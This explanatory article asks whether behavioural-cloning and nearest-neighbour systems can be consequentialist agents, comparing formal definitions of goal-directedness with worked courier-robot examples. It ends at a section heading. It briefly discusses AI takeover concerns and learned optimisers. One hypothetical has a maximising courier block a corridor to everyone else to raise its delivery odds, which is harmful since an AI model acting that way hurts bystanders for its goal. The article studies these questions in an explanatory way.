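# Can nearest-neighbour and imitation-trained systems behave as consequentialist agents?

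## The question and the kinds of system it concerns

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act from recordings of others, such as a person driving a car or writing text, or a computer program solving a puzzle. Some imitation-trained systems compress the recordings into a neural network. Nearest-neighbour systems keep the recordings and, when they have to act, look up the stored case most like the present one. A consequentialist agent chooses actions because of the outcomes they lead to, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves and replies and plays the move with the best result. Engineers don't build either of the first two kinds of system to choose actions this way.

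People and chess programs choose actions by their outcomes, and records of their behaviour reflect this. A system that imitates them well might come to pursue the same goals, or it might only repeat their actions, which work as long as circumstances stay the same. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because many of their concerns are about systems that pursue goals, and because language models are first trained to imitate written text.

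### Policies, demonstrators and two ways to copy

A hypothetical courier robot brings parcels to an office with a near door, A, and a far door, B. For some weeks operators drive the robot by remote control while it records its sensor readings and their steering. They nearly always use A. Then the robot starts to drive itself, and one morning A is locked, though B still leads to the office.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. Part of a policy might be "At the junction, turn towards A with probability 0.95 and towards B with probability 0.05". The demonstrator is the person or program whose recorded actions serve as training examples, here the operators. Demonstrators need not be good at the task, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows any policy in that role. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), the demonstrator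 is a search program that puts jobs into a good order, and a network learns from the program's finished schedules which job to place next.

Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. With $N$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_k$ and an action $a_k$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest loss, which the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes as

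$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the demonstrator took. The formula has no term for whether the parcel arrived. Under the probabilities above, a recorded turn towards A adds about 0.05 to the sum and a turn towards B adds about 3.0. If the operators took A in 95 of 100 runs from that junction, with the same sensor readings each time, those probabilities give the lowest possible average.

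A nearest-neighbour policy finds the stored situations most similar to the present one and reuses their actions. The simplest version, which *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) uses as a baseline, memorises all the training data and returns the action stored with the closest observation:

$$\pi(s) = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \, d(s, s_i)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance between situations. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, take the $k$ closest examples and average their actions, with weights that shrink as distance grows:

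$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp(-\lVert e - e^{(i)}\rVert)\, a^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp(-\lVert e - e^{(i)}\rVert)}$$

The $e$ in this rule is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a camera image. With two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, the nearer one gets about 73% of the weight. The method assumes that similar observations require similar actions. A corridor with a locked door may look almost the same as that corridor with the door open, so the courier's behaviour depends heavily on whether the distance measure reflects the lock.

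Some systems combine cloning with lookup. Ordinary behavioural cloning discards the demonstrations once training ends, but *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost et al., 2026) describes robot policies that retrieve nearby demonstrations at run time and pass them to a trained network. The network proposes an action from each neighbour and from how the present situation differs from it.

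Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they earned more reward. A courier that gets one point per delivery and tries both doors when A is locked will come to favour B on such mornings. An imitation learner receives no such signal, as Foster and colleagues stress; it sees only what the demonstrator did. The formulas can still look alike. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning for language models as guess-and-check. The model produces guesses, a reward function scores them, and the model is then trained on them with the ordinary prediction loss, weighted by score. If the score is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, this amounts to behavioural cloning of the model's own successes.

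A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training is a special case of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. A base model is therefore an imitator in the strict sense, though its demonstrators are unusually numerous and varied.

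Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training examples. The locked door is one instance, if A was open in every recorded run. Pari and colleagues measured a milder shift, in which their robot succeeded in 80% of attempts on cabinet doors from its demonstrations and 40% in new scenes. A policy's own errors can also cause the shift. For example, if a cloned driving policy steers slightly wrong, the car ends up nearer the verge than any human driver let it get, and the policy's next prediction is worse. In the classical analysis, a policy that errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's situations can lose up to about $\varepsilon H^2$ in reward over $H$ steps, because it can err at any step and one error can spoil every step after it. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid this growth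 if the total reward is bounded and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when the learner cannot represent that policy, the errors again grow with the length of the sequence.

### Where the question comes from

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), proposed imitation as a basis for safe AI in the mid-2010s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, credited him with the idea in *Imitation-based agent*, a wiki entry of June 2016. Yudkowsky defined such an agent as one whose central loop is to output the behaviour closest to what a reference human would do. He wrote that imitation was attractive partly because supervised learning, the best-understood branch of machine learning, makes "do what the human would do" much easier to specify than a goal. He added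 that copying might also remove undesirable behaviours that come from being a consequentialist with goals and that the human would clearly never show.

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the online encyclopaedia project Arbital, Christiano called the simplest version a copycat, an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. The drawback, he noted in *Act based agents*, also on Arbital, is that such a system has only as much foresight as its user, though he thought this was in some sense the source of its robustness.

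Christiano (2016) thought that imitation was far more common than researchers assumed. In *How common is imitation?*, he observed that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Reinforcement learning was the notable exception.

People plan, so a system trained to imitate them might plan too. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* argues that an AI that imitates a human reasoning about consequences must represent that reasoning somewhere inside itself. The dispute continues. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments, published between 2008 and 2023, that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could threaten human survival.

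### Rich domains

In noughts and crosses, we could explain why a system never loses without asking whether it is trying to win. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions. A perfect player could write down a best move for every position, and a system that copied the list would never lose.

A rich domain is a setting with too many situations and ways of acting to list or to cover with examples. With 20 doors, each open or locked, the courier's building has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible layouts, and operators who gave one demonstration a minute, day and night, would need about two years to cover each layout once. A computer could list a million layouts, but not every arrangement of people, trolleys and wet floors that the robot might meet between the doors.

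According to the Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain*, a rich domain must be large, and its known workings must not let anyone rule out that some event will happen or that some goal can be reached. Real chess meets the second condition because, as Yudkowsky remarks in *Logical game*, a player can bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the board when nobody is looking. Chess is certainly a narrow domain only if we imagine a universe that consists of the board, the rules and two players.

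An imitator in a rich domain has to act in situations that nobody demonstrated, so it cannot always copy exactly what the demonstrator did. Christiano came to regard this as a serious flaw in the copycat. Suppose a human stacks some blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the human does, but needs ten seconds to stack them. A robot that always fails will match the human in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks the blocks will never match, because the human never stacks slowly. By several natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the human never did, so the designer has to reintroduce the outcome somewhere in the system's design.

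### Three separate questions

"Does it pursue goals?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

A system shows outcome-sensitive behaviour if it changes what it does when reaching the same outcome requires a different action. We can test for this by locking door A and seeing whether the courier goes to door B.

A system plans internally if it predicts the results of candidate actions at run time and chooses by those predictions. A robot courier might consult a floor plan, work out that the route through A is blocked today, and pick B. A courier with the stored rule "red lamp on A, turn right" would make the same turn without predicting anything. Because both act the same way that morning, telling them apart requires testing them on many unfamiliar layouts or inspecting how they work inside.

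One question is whether the system's history includes selection by outcome, meaning that something kept or strengthened actions, data or parameters because of their results. Reinforcement learning selects by outcome by definition. An operator who deletes failed runs before behavioural cloning also selects by outcome, even though the training that follows is pure imitation.

The same system can get a yes on one of these questions and a no on another. Arbital describes a program that learned the video game Pong by reinforcement learning and may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle. It may only re-execute policies that won before. If so, outcomes selected its moves, but it does not plan. Its behaviour is sensitive to outcomes in a limited way, since it moves the paddle differently for different balls, but it would probably fail if someone reversed the controls. A courier with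 a hand-written route-finder plans and copes with the locked door, but no training selected its behaviour. A courier trained by reinforcement while A was always open may drive straight to the locked door, even though its past deliveries were rewarded.

Christiano used the same separation in his own proposal, described in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human performs a task in whatever way is easiest to copy, a learner tries to pass for the human, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart. The learner's score depends only on whether it fools the evaluator. Christiano claimed that nothing in the scheme except the human's own decisions optimises for effects in the outside world. This claim is about how the learner is selected, and it leaves open what the trained learner computes when it acts.

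Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue on similar grounds that behavioural tests alone are not enough. An agent that has the goal may fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when that serves it. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which moved one square at a time through small text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed and the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Where two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The last two figures suggest that the model tends to pick up keys whether or not they open anything, and so that its perfect score with the locked door does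 not reflect sensitivity to outcomes alone.

### Why language-model agents are mixed evidence

GPT-OSS-20B was also trained in a way typical of current language-model agents. Developers first train a base model to predict text, which is imitation, and then apply reinforcement learning, which is selection by outcome. When such an agent finds its way round a locked door, we can't tell from that success which stage of training produced it.

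It can be hard to tell whether imitation or reinforcement learning produced a behaviour, as a small experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues shows. They trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, to say whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of a given symbol. A quarter of the training examples spelled out the intermediate steps and the rest gave only the answer. After training on millions of examples by prediction alone, the model's most likely answers were no better than chance, but it had already learned to produce the long, correct solutions, which appeared in about a quarter of random samples. A short period of reinforcement learning made these solutions the usual response and raised accuracy to 100%. To credit imitation with an agent's behaviour, one would therefore want to see that behaviour in the model before reinforcement learning, checking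 many samples and not only the most likely output.

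## What counts as a consequentialist agent

Researchers have proposed at least five definitions of what it means to choose actions because of their outcomes, and a machine can meet one definition but not another. Four machines illustrate the differences.

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than 20 °C and off when it is warmer.

A chess endgame tablebase is a file that holds a best move for every position with only a few pieces left. Complete tables exist for endings with up to seven pieces, including kings. Programmers build them backwards, starting from every position in which the player to move is in checkmate, which is a loss. A position is a win if some move puts the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move puts the opponent in a won one. They apply these two rules repeatedly until no more positions can be marked as wins or losses, and the rest are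 draws. A chess program can then play these endings perfectly by looking up each position and making the stored move.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by lookup. Its programmers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one side always replies as a sensible person might. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with exactly what has been said so far, and types the next line from it.

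The courier is the cloned robot that turns towards door A 95% of the time and towards B otherwise. Its cameras don't pick up the lock, so it does this whether A is open or not.

### Maximising a utility function

Decision theorists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility for some such function. Some writers on AI risk took this to mean that a very capable system must pursue goals, because it would be unlikely to leave obvious inconsistencies in its choices.

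Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the theorem can't carry that conclusion, because a suitable utility function exists for any behaviour at all. His construction gives utility to histories, that is, to everything the system has observed and done. If $\pi$ is a policy that picks one action $\pi(h)$ after each history $h$, let

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

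The policy $\pi$ receives a reward of 1 at every step, which is the most any policy can receive per step. If a run can end early, however, another policy might depart from $\pi$ once, prolong the run and collect more reward in total. Giving no reward after the first departure from $\pi$ fixes this.

Under this definition all four machines are utility maximisers. The courier, which randomises, maximises a function that gives 1 to either turn, as would a courier that tossed a coin. A thermostat with a stuck switch and Shah's example of a robot that only twitches also qualify. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about a bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap.

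The claim has content only if we limit what the utility function may depend on. Suppose a man prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps he holds the same fruit and has lost three pence. If he values his pennies, no utility function of what he holds can explain this, but a function of histories can, by giving a high number to trading in circles. If utility may depend only on the state of the world, and not on actions, behaviour can fail to fit it. We also have to exclude the function that gives every state the same number, because every policy maximises it.

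Suppose the courier's utility is 1 if the parcel reaches the office and 0 if it doesn't. With A locked, a maximiser takes B every time and gets 1. The courier gets 0.05 on average, so it is not maximising this function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions another remedy, penalising complicated utility functions. A function that merely lists a policy's own actions would then be penalised about as heavily as a full description of the policy.

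*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherent choice and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that there is a pressure towards such behaviour. That pressure would matter a good deal for forecasts of how AI systems develop, but it doesn't settle whether a particular current system is an agent.

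### Agent or device

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is a useful way to predict it. He called this the intentional stance, in contrast to the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabolic path unexplained, so Newton's laws do better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer considers a set of agent hypotheses, each of which consists of a goal and a rate of mistakes, and a set of device hypotheses, each of which maps inputs directly to outputs. If the two sets start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

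$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same average for the devices.

Suppose we watch a courier for 20 mornings, and A is locked on ten of them. The agent hypothesis is "take the shortest open route", with an unknown error rate. The device hypothesis is a table with an unknown probability of turning towards A for each of the door's two states. If the courier turns towards A every morning, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give $M_d = \tfrac{1}{11}\times\tfrac{1}{11} = \tfrac{1}{121}$ for the device and $M_g = \tfrac{1}{21}\big/\tbinom{20}{10}$, or about one in 3.9 million, for the agent. That favours the device by about 32,000 to one. If the courier takes the shortest open route every morning, $M_g$ rises to $\tfrac{1}{21}$ while $M_d$ stays the same,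 and the probability of an agent is 0.85.

The second result is fairly weak because "A if open, B if locked" is nearly as short a description as the goal. In a building with 20 doors, describing the courier as a device requires a separate entry for every layout, while describing its goal takes no more words than before. Each new layout that the courier handles well further supports describing it as an agent, so this definition has the most evidence to draw on in rich domains.

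Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent hypothesis gave the triangle one of the balloons as its goal. The device hypotheses were rules that depended only on the cell in front and the previous move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

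When the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another, an observer whose hypotheses allowed an agent to switch goals classed it as an agent. Without those hypotheses, the observer would have classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the observer's assumptions, and they call their definition relative.

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that supports the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge", because "keep the room near 20 °C" and "if cold, switch on" are about equally simple. They more firmly class as an agent the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Without AlphaGo's search, the network is purely reactive, but it still plays well. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of the network than a full mechanical one, which would be a long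 list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

The tablebase seems to belong with AlphaGo's network, but a few pages of code can rebuild the entire file, and that code also counts as a description of a device. Orseau and colleagues describe this difficulty in general terms. If the observer measures simplicity by program length alone, the description of an agent as a device is never much longer than the program that works out its best actions. If the observer also counts computing time, the gap between the two can widen, and the tablebase looks more like an agent.

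### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the comparison of agent and device looks only at what a system actually does. It may therefore classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since such a rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water. They add that compression can't tell us much about a system with only one binary choice to make, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

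The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore yields cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent by this definition.

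The timing of a change matters, and Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the system settles on its policy from those made afterwards. In a repeated experiment, the first kind holds in every round, so the mouse can learn about it, while the second affects a single round after learning has finished. Experimenters can use further interventions to find out what a system pursues for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

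A thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished policy, without further updates, generally doesn't.

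The same two answers apply to the tablebase. If the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a win for the player who causes it, the file would keep supplying the old moves, but rerunning the program that built it with the new rules would produce new ones.

When the lock on A becomes permanent, retraining the cloned courier on the old recordings produces the same courier. The operators have to notice the lock, steer towards B and make new recordings. A system of this kind adapts only through its demonstrators, who respond to outcomes, whereas reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar route through data in content recommenders. Suppose the designers reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and build that model from past user data. A change in how people react to content then changes the predictions, and so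 the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, this recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way, though its reward seems at first to rule that out.

A courier with the rule "red lamp on A, turn right" is hard to classify. It responds correctly when the lamp comes on, but its policy hasn't changed, because the policy always included that response. If a builder swapped the corridors so that a right turn led to a dead end, the courier would still turn right. Outcome-sensitive behaviour is therefore easier to achieve than adaptation as Kenton and colleagues define it.

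Block's machine shows how far stored reactions could go in principle. If a visitor announces a new prize for making her laugh, the list already contains sensible replies to that announcement, so the machine will answer much as a person would. To the visitor it seems to adapt, although only its place in the list has changed. It responds only to what the visitor types.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

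MacDermott and colleagues keep Dennett's idea but replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, and measure it relative to a stated utility function $U$. The calculation starts from every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, it takes the policy that is as random as possible while still reaching that level. This gives a family $\Pi_U$ of predictions, from a highly competent pursuer of $U$ to a hopeless one. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than a uniform guess:

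$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

$D$ runs over the decisions, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is the information available at each one, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. With a single decision, the predictions have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s])}$$

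where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable pursuit of $U$, zero means random choice and a negative value means pursuit of the opposite.

In MacDermott and colleagues' two-action example, a mouse sees cheese on one side and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction also gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, which requires $\beta=\log 2$. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\log\tfrac12=-0.69$ for a prediction that gives both actions equal probability. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

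We can score the courier in the same way, with +1 for taking the quickest open route and −1 for anything else. If A is open every morning, the courier is right 95% of the time and scores 0.49. If A is locked on half the mornings, the courier is right half the time overall. No value of $\beta$ improves on a coin toss, so the score is 0. If A is locked every morning, the score is 0.49 again, because consistent failure counts as evidence of goal-directedness under MEG, just as consistent success does. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

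The courier's policy stays the same while the mornings differ. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that actually arise, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

The choice of variables in the utility function matters just as much. If the function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, by Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect to learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs. A utility function over later effects of the text, such as whether a reader changes her mind, would be more informative, but computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, which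 may be impractical when the environment is large.

Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target in a 4-by-10 grid from one square to several, an optimal policy's score relative to the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well. The tablebase's score depends on the position for the same reason. Its stored move is strong evidence if no other move wins, but very weak evidence if nearly every move does.

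### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its algorithm rather than its behaviour. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that most living things are not optimisers either. Plants, for example, carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, while human brains also search for ways to reach goals.

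By this standard, the tablebase does not optimise anything, although it plays perfectly. Before the game began, the building program went through the possible moves and replies, compared them by result and recorded the winning ones. The case is less clear for the many tablebases that store the value of each position rather than a move. A program that uses one of these has to list its legal moves, look up the position after each and choose the best, which is a search one move deep. Two programs could play identical games from equivalent files even though only one of them searches during the game.

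Block invented his machine to defend what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 reply, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Both were writing about intelligence, but the pursuit of goals raises the same issue. If Block is right, no amount of conversation with a system could establish that it plans.

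But nobody could build the machine. If a visitor could make only 1,000 different remarks at each turn and spoke 30 times, there would be $10^{90}$ possible sequences of her remarks alone, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A tablebase is feasible because endings with seven pieces are a small domain. Any real system that converses well for an hour has to construct replies that nobody stored, but it does not have to search for replies with good outcomes to do so.

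The table gives each machine's result under the five definitions.

| Definition | Thermostat | Tablebase | Block's machine | Cloned courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises some utility over histories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent rather than device (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Agent, if computing time counts | Agent, if computing time counts | Device |
| Adapts at run time (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Only to what the visitor types | No |
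| Adapts together with its makers (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new recordings |
| Degree of goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | High for room temperature | High where few moves win | High for sounding sensible | 0 to 0.49, depending on the lock |
| Searches internally (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |

In the strict sense, a consequentialist agent does what the last row describes. In the looser senses, a system counts if a goal predicts its behaviour well or if its behaviour adapts when the effects of that behaviour change. The row about makers concerns where a policy came from, so it is closest to the question of selection by outcome.

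The strict sense matters for safety mainly because it suggests how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser to keep pursuing its objective after a distribution shift, because it computes its actions from that objective, whereas a tablebase has no moves for positions outside its file. However, they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

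### Satisficing, bounded maximising and bounded utility

None of these definitions requires an agent to act perfectly. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' definition make mistakes at some rate, and MEG covers every level of competence. But agents can fall short of the best action in different ways, and the differences are easy to overlook.

A bounded maximiser takes the best option it can find with limited computation, knowledge or choice of options. A satisficer, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, takes the first option that is good enough. Suppose a courier can take a parcel to an office by a corridor, a lift or a courtyard, which it considers in that order, and the probabilities of arriving on time are 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 rejects the corridor, accepts the lift and stops looking. A bounded maximiser with time to assess only two routes compares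 the corridor with the lift and also takes the lift. If both are given more time, the maximiser assesses the courtyard and switches to it, while the satisficer stays with the lift.

The measures described on the previous pages handle such systems poorly. Relative to on-time delivery, a courier that always takes the lift, the second-best of three routes, has a MEG of about 0.11 out of a possible 1.10. The score is low because the predictions behind MEG always favour either the best route or the worst, so they can't give the middle one a high probability. A system can therefore score low even if it carefully weighs outcomes but settles for less than the best option, or never reaches the best option.

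Having a bounded utility function is different from satisficing. A bounded utility function has values that cannot go beyond some limit, such as 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for one that doesn't. Both couriers may have this function, and so may a third that assesses every route it can think of. The limit on utility does not limit the courier's effort. After finding the courtyard, the third courier can still gain by raising its chance of arriving on time from 0.99 to 0.999, perhaps by blocking the corridor to everyone else. If it is a true maximiser, it will do so whenever that sacrifices nothing it values. A satisficer can have a utility function with no upper limit, such as the total number of parcels it ever delivers, and still stop for the day at fifty.

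## Nearest-neighbour systems that copy stored actions

A maximising courier and a satisficing one both compare routes by their chance of delivering the parcel on time. A nearest-neighbour courier instead finds recorded situations that resemble its current one and does what the operators did then. Whether the parcel arrives depends on what the operators chose and on how the courier measures similarity.

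### From a situation to an action

Resemblance here means a small distance between two lists of numbers, either raw sensor readings or embeddings. The courier combines the actions from the $k$ closest moments by a vote if the actions are separate choices such as "A" and "B", or by a weighted average if they are quantities such as steering angles.

Most of the difficulty lies in the distance. Suppose the courier records only its position $x$ along the corridor, in metres, and whether A is locked. Let the distance to stored case $i$ be the difference in position, plus a penalty $w$ if the door was in the other state:

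$$d_i = |x - x_i| + w\cdot[\text{door state differs}]$$

This morning the courier is at position 3 and A is locked. Its memory holds two cases.

| Stored case | Stored action | Distance if $w=1$ | Distance if $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 3, A open | Go to A | 1 | 3 |
| Position 5, A locked | Go to B | 2 | 2 |

If $w$ is 1, the courier copies the case with the open door and drives to a locked door. If $w$ is 3, it goes to B and delivers the parcel. The recordings and the procedure are the same both times. The distance measure encodes that a lock matters more than two metres of corridor, and somebody has to build that in. An engineer could choose $w$ by hand. She could also try several values and keep the one that gets the most parcels delivered, which would be selection by outcome, though of a single number. Or she could use the recordings alone to look for the value that makes neighbouring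 cases agree in their actions.

Averaging can also produce an action that matches none of the stored ones. Suppose the stored actions are steering angles, 90° left for A and 90° right for B, and the courier averages both cases with $w=3$. Pari and colleagues' weighting rule gives 73% of the weight to the case that went to B, so the courier steers about 42° to the right, possibly into a wall. *DiffClone* (2024) gives the rule with squared distances, which would raise that weight to 99% and the angle to 89°. A vote would avoid the problem here, but a robot arm's movements are mostly quantities rather than discrete choices.

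Lookup has one practical advantage when things change, which is that new demonstrations are easy to add, as Pari and colleagues point out. If an operator records one turn towards B from position 3 with A locked, that case is at distance 0 this morning, and a courier that copies the single nearest case will copy that turn for any positive $w$, with no retraining. Adapting the embedding is harder, and Pari and colleagues saw no easy way to do it when the scene changes drastically.

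### What unlimited examples guarantee

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the basic theorem about nearest neighbours in 1967. It concerns classification, but an action can play the part of a class. Suppose the recorded situations and the new ones come independently from the same source, and count an error whenever the copied action differs from what the demonstrator would do now. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach, even one that knew the demonstrator's exact probabilities. With $M$ possible actions, and under mild conditions, the error rate of copying the single nearest case approaches a limit $R$ as the number of examples grows, where

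$$R^* \le R \le R^*\left(2-\frac{M}{M-1}R^*\right)$$

With enough examples, the nearest stored case is so close to the current one that the demonstrator's action probabilities are practically the same in both. The stored action and the demonstrator's present action are then like two independent draws from one distribution, so the error rate is at most about twice the minimum possible. If the demonstrator chooses A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05, two such draws differ with probability $2\times0.95\times0.05=0.095$, while always predicting A would be wrong 5% of the time.

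Charles Stone showed in 1977 how to close that gap. If $k$ grows without limit as examples accumulate, but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of their number, the error rate of the vote approaches $R^*$. One way to do this is to set $k$ to the square root of the number of examples, which gives 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million. Stone's theorem holds for any distribution of situations, as long as each situation can be described by a list of numbers of fixed length, and it doesn't require the demonstrator's behaviour to vary smoothly between situations. When the actions are quantities, the average of the neighbours' actions approaches the demonstrator's average action in that situation.

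If the demonstrator is a maximiser that always takes the one best action, and the recordings include everything it bases its choice on, then $R^*$ is 0. With unlimited examples and a suitable $k$, the copy agrees with the maximiser almost everywhere. It goes to B when A is locked and takes the stairs when the lift is out, without predicting any outcomes. If two actions are equally good, a system that takes a vote among the neighbours can choose either, but one that averages their actions may cause a collision by combining a left turn and a right turn.

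The guarantee applies to the average error, with each situation weighted by how often it occurred in the recordings. If A is locked on one morning in 10,000, a courier that ignores locks is wrong at that junction only 0.01% of the time, and even a very large memory may contain no example of the lock. The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly the error approaches its limit as the memory grows, so a million examples may or may not be enough.

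### Why rich domains defeat the guarantee

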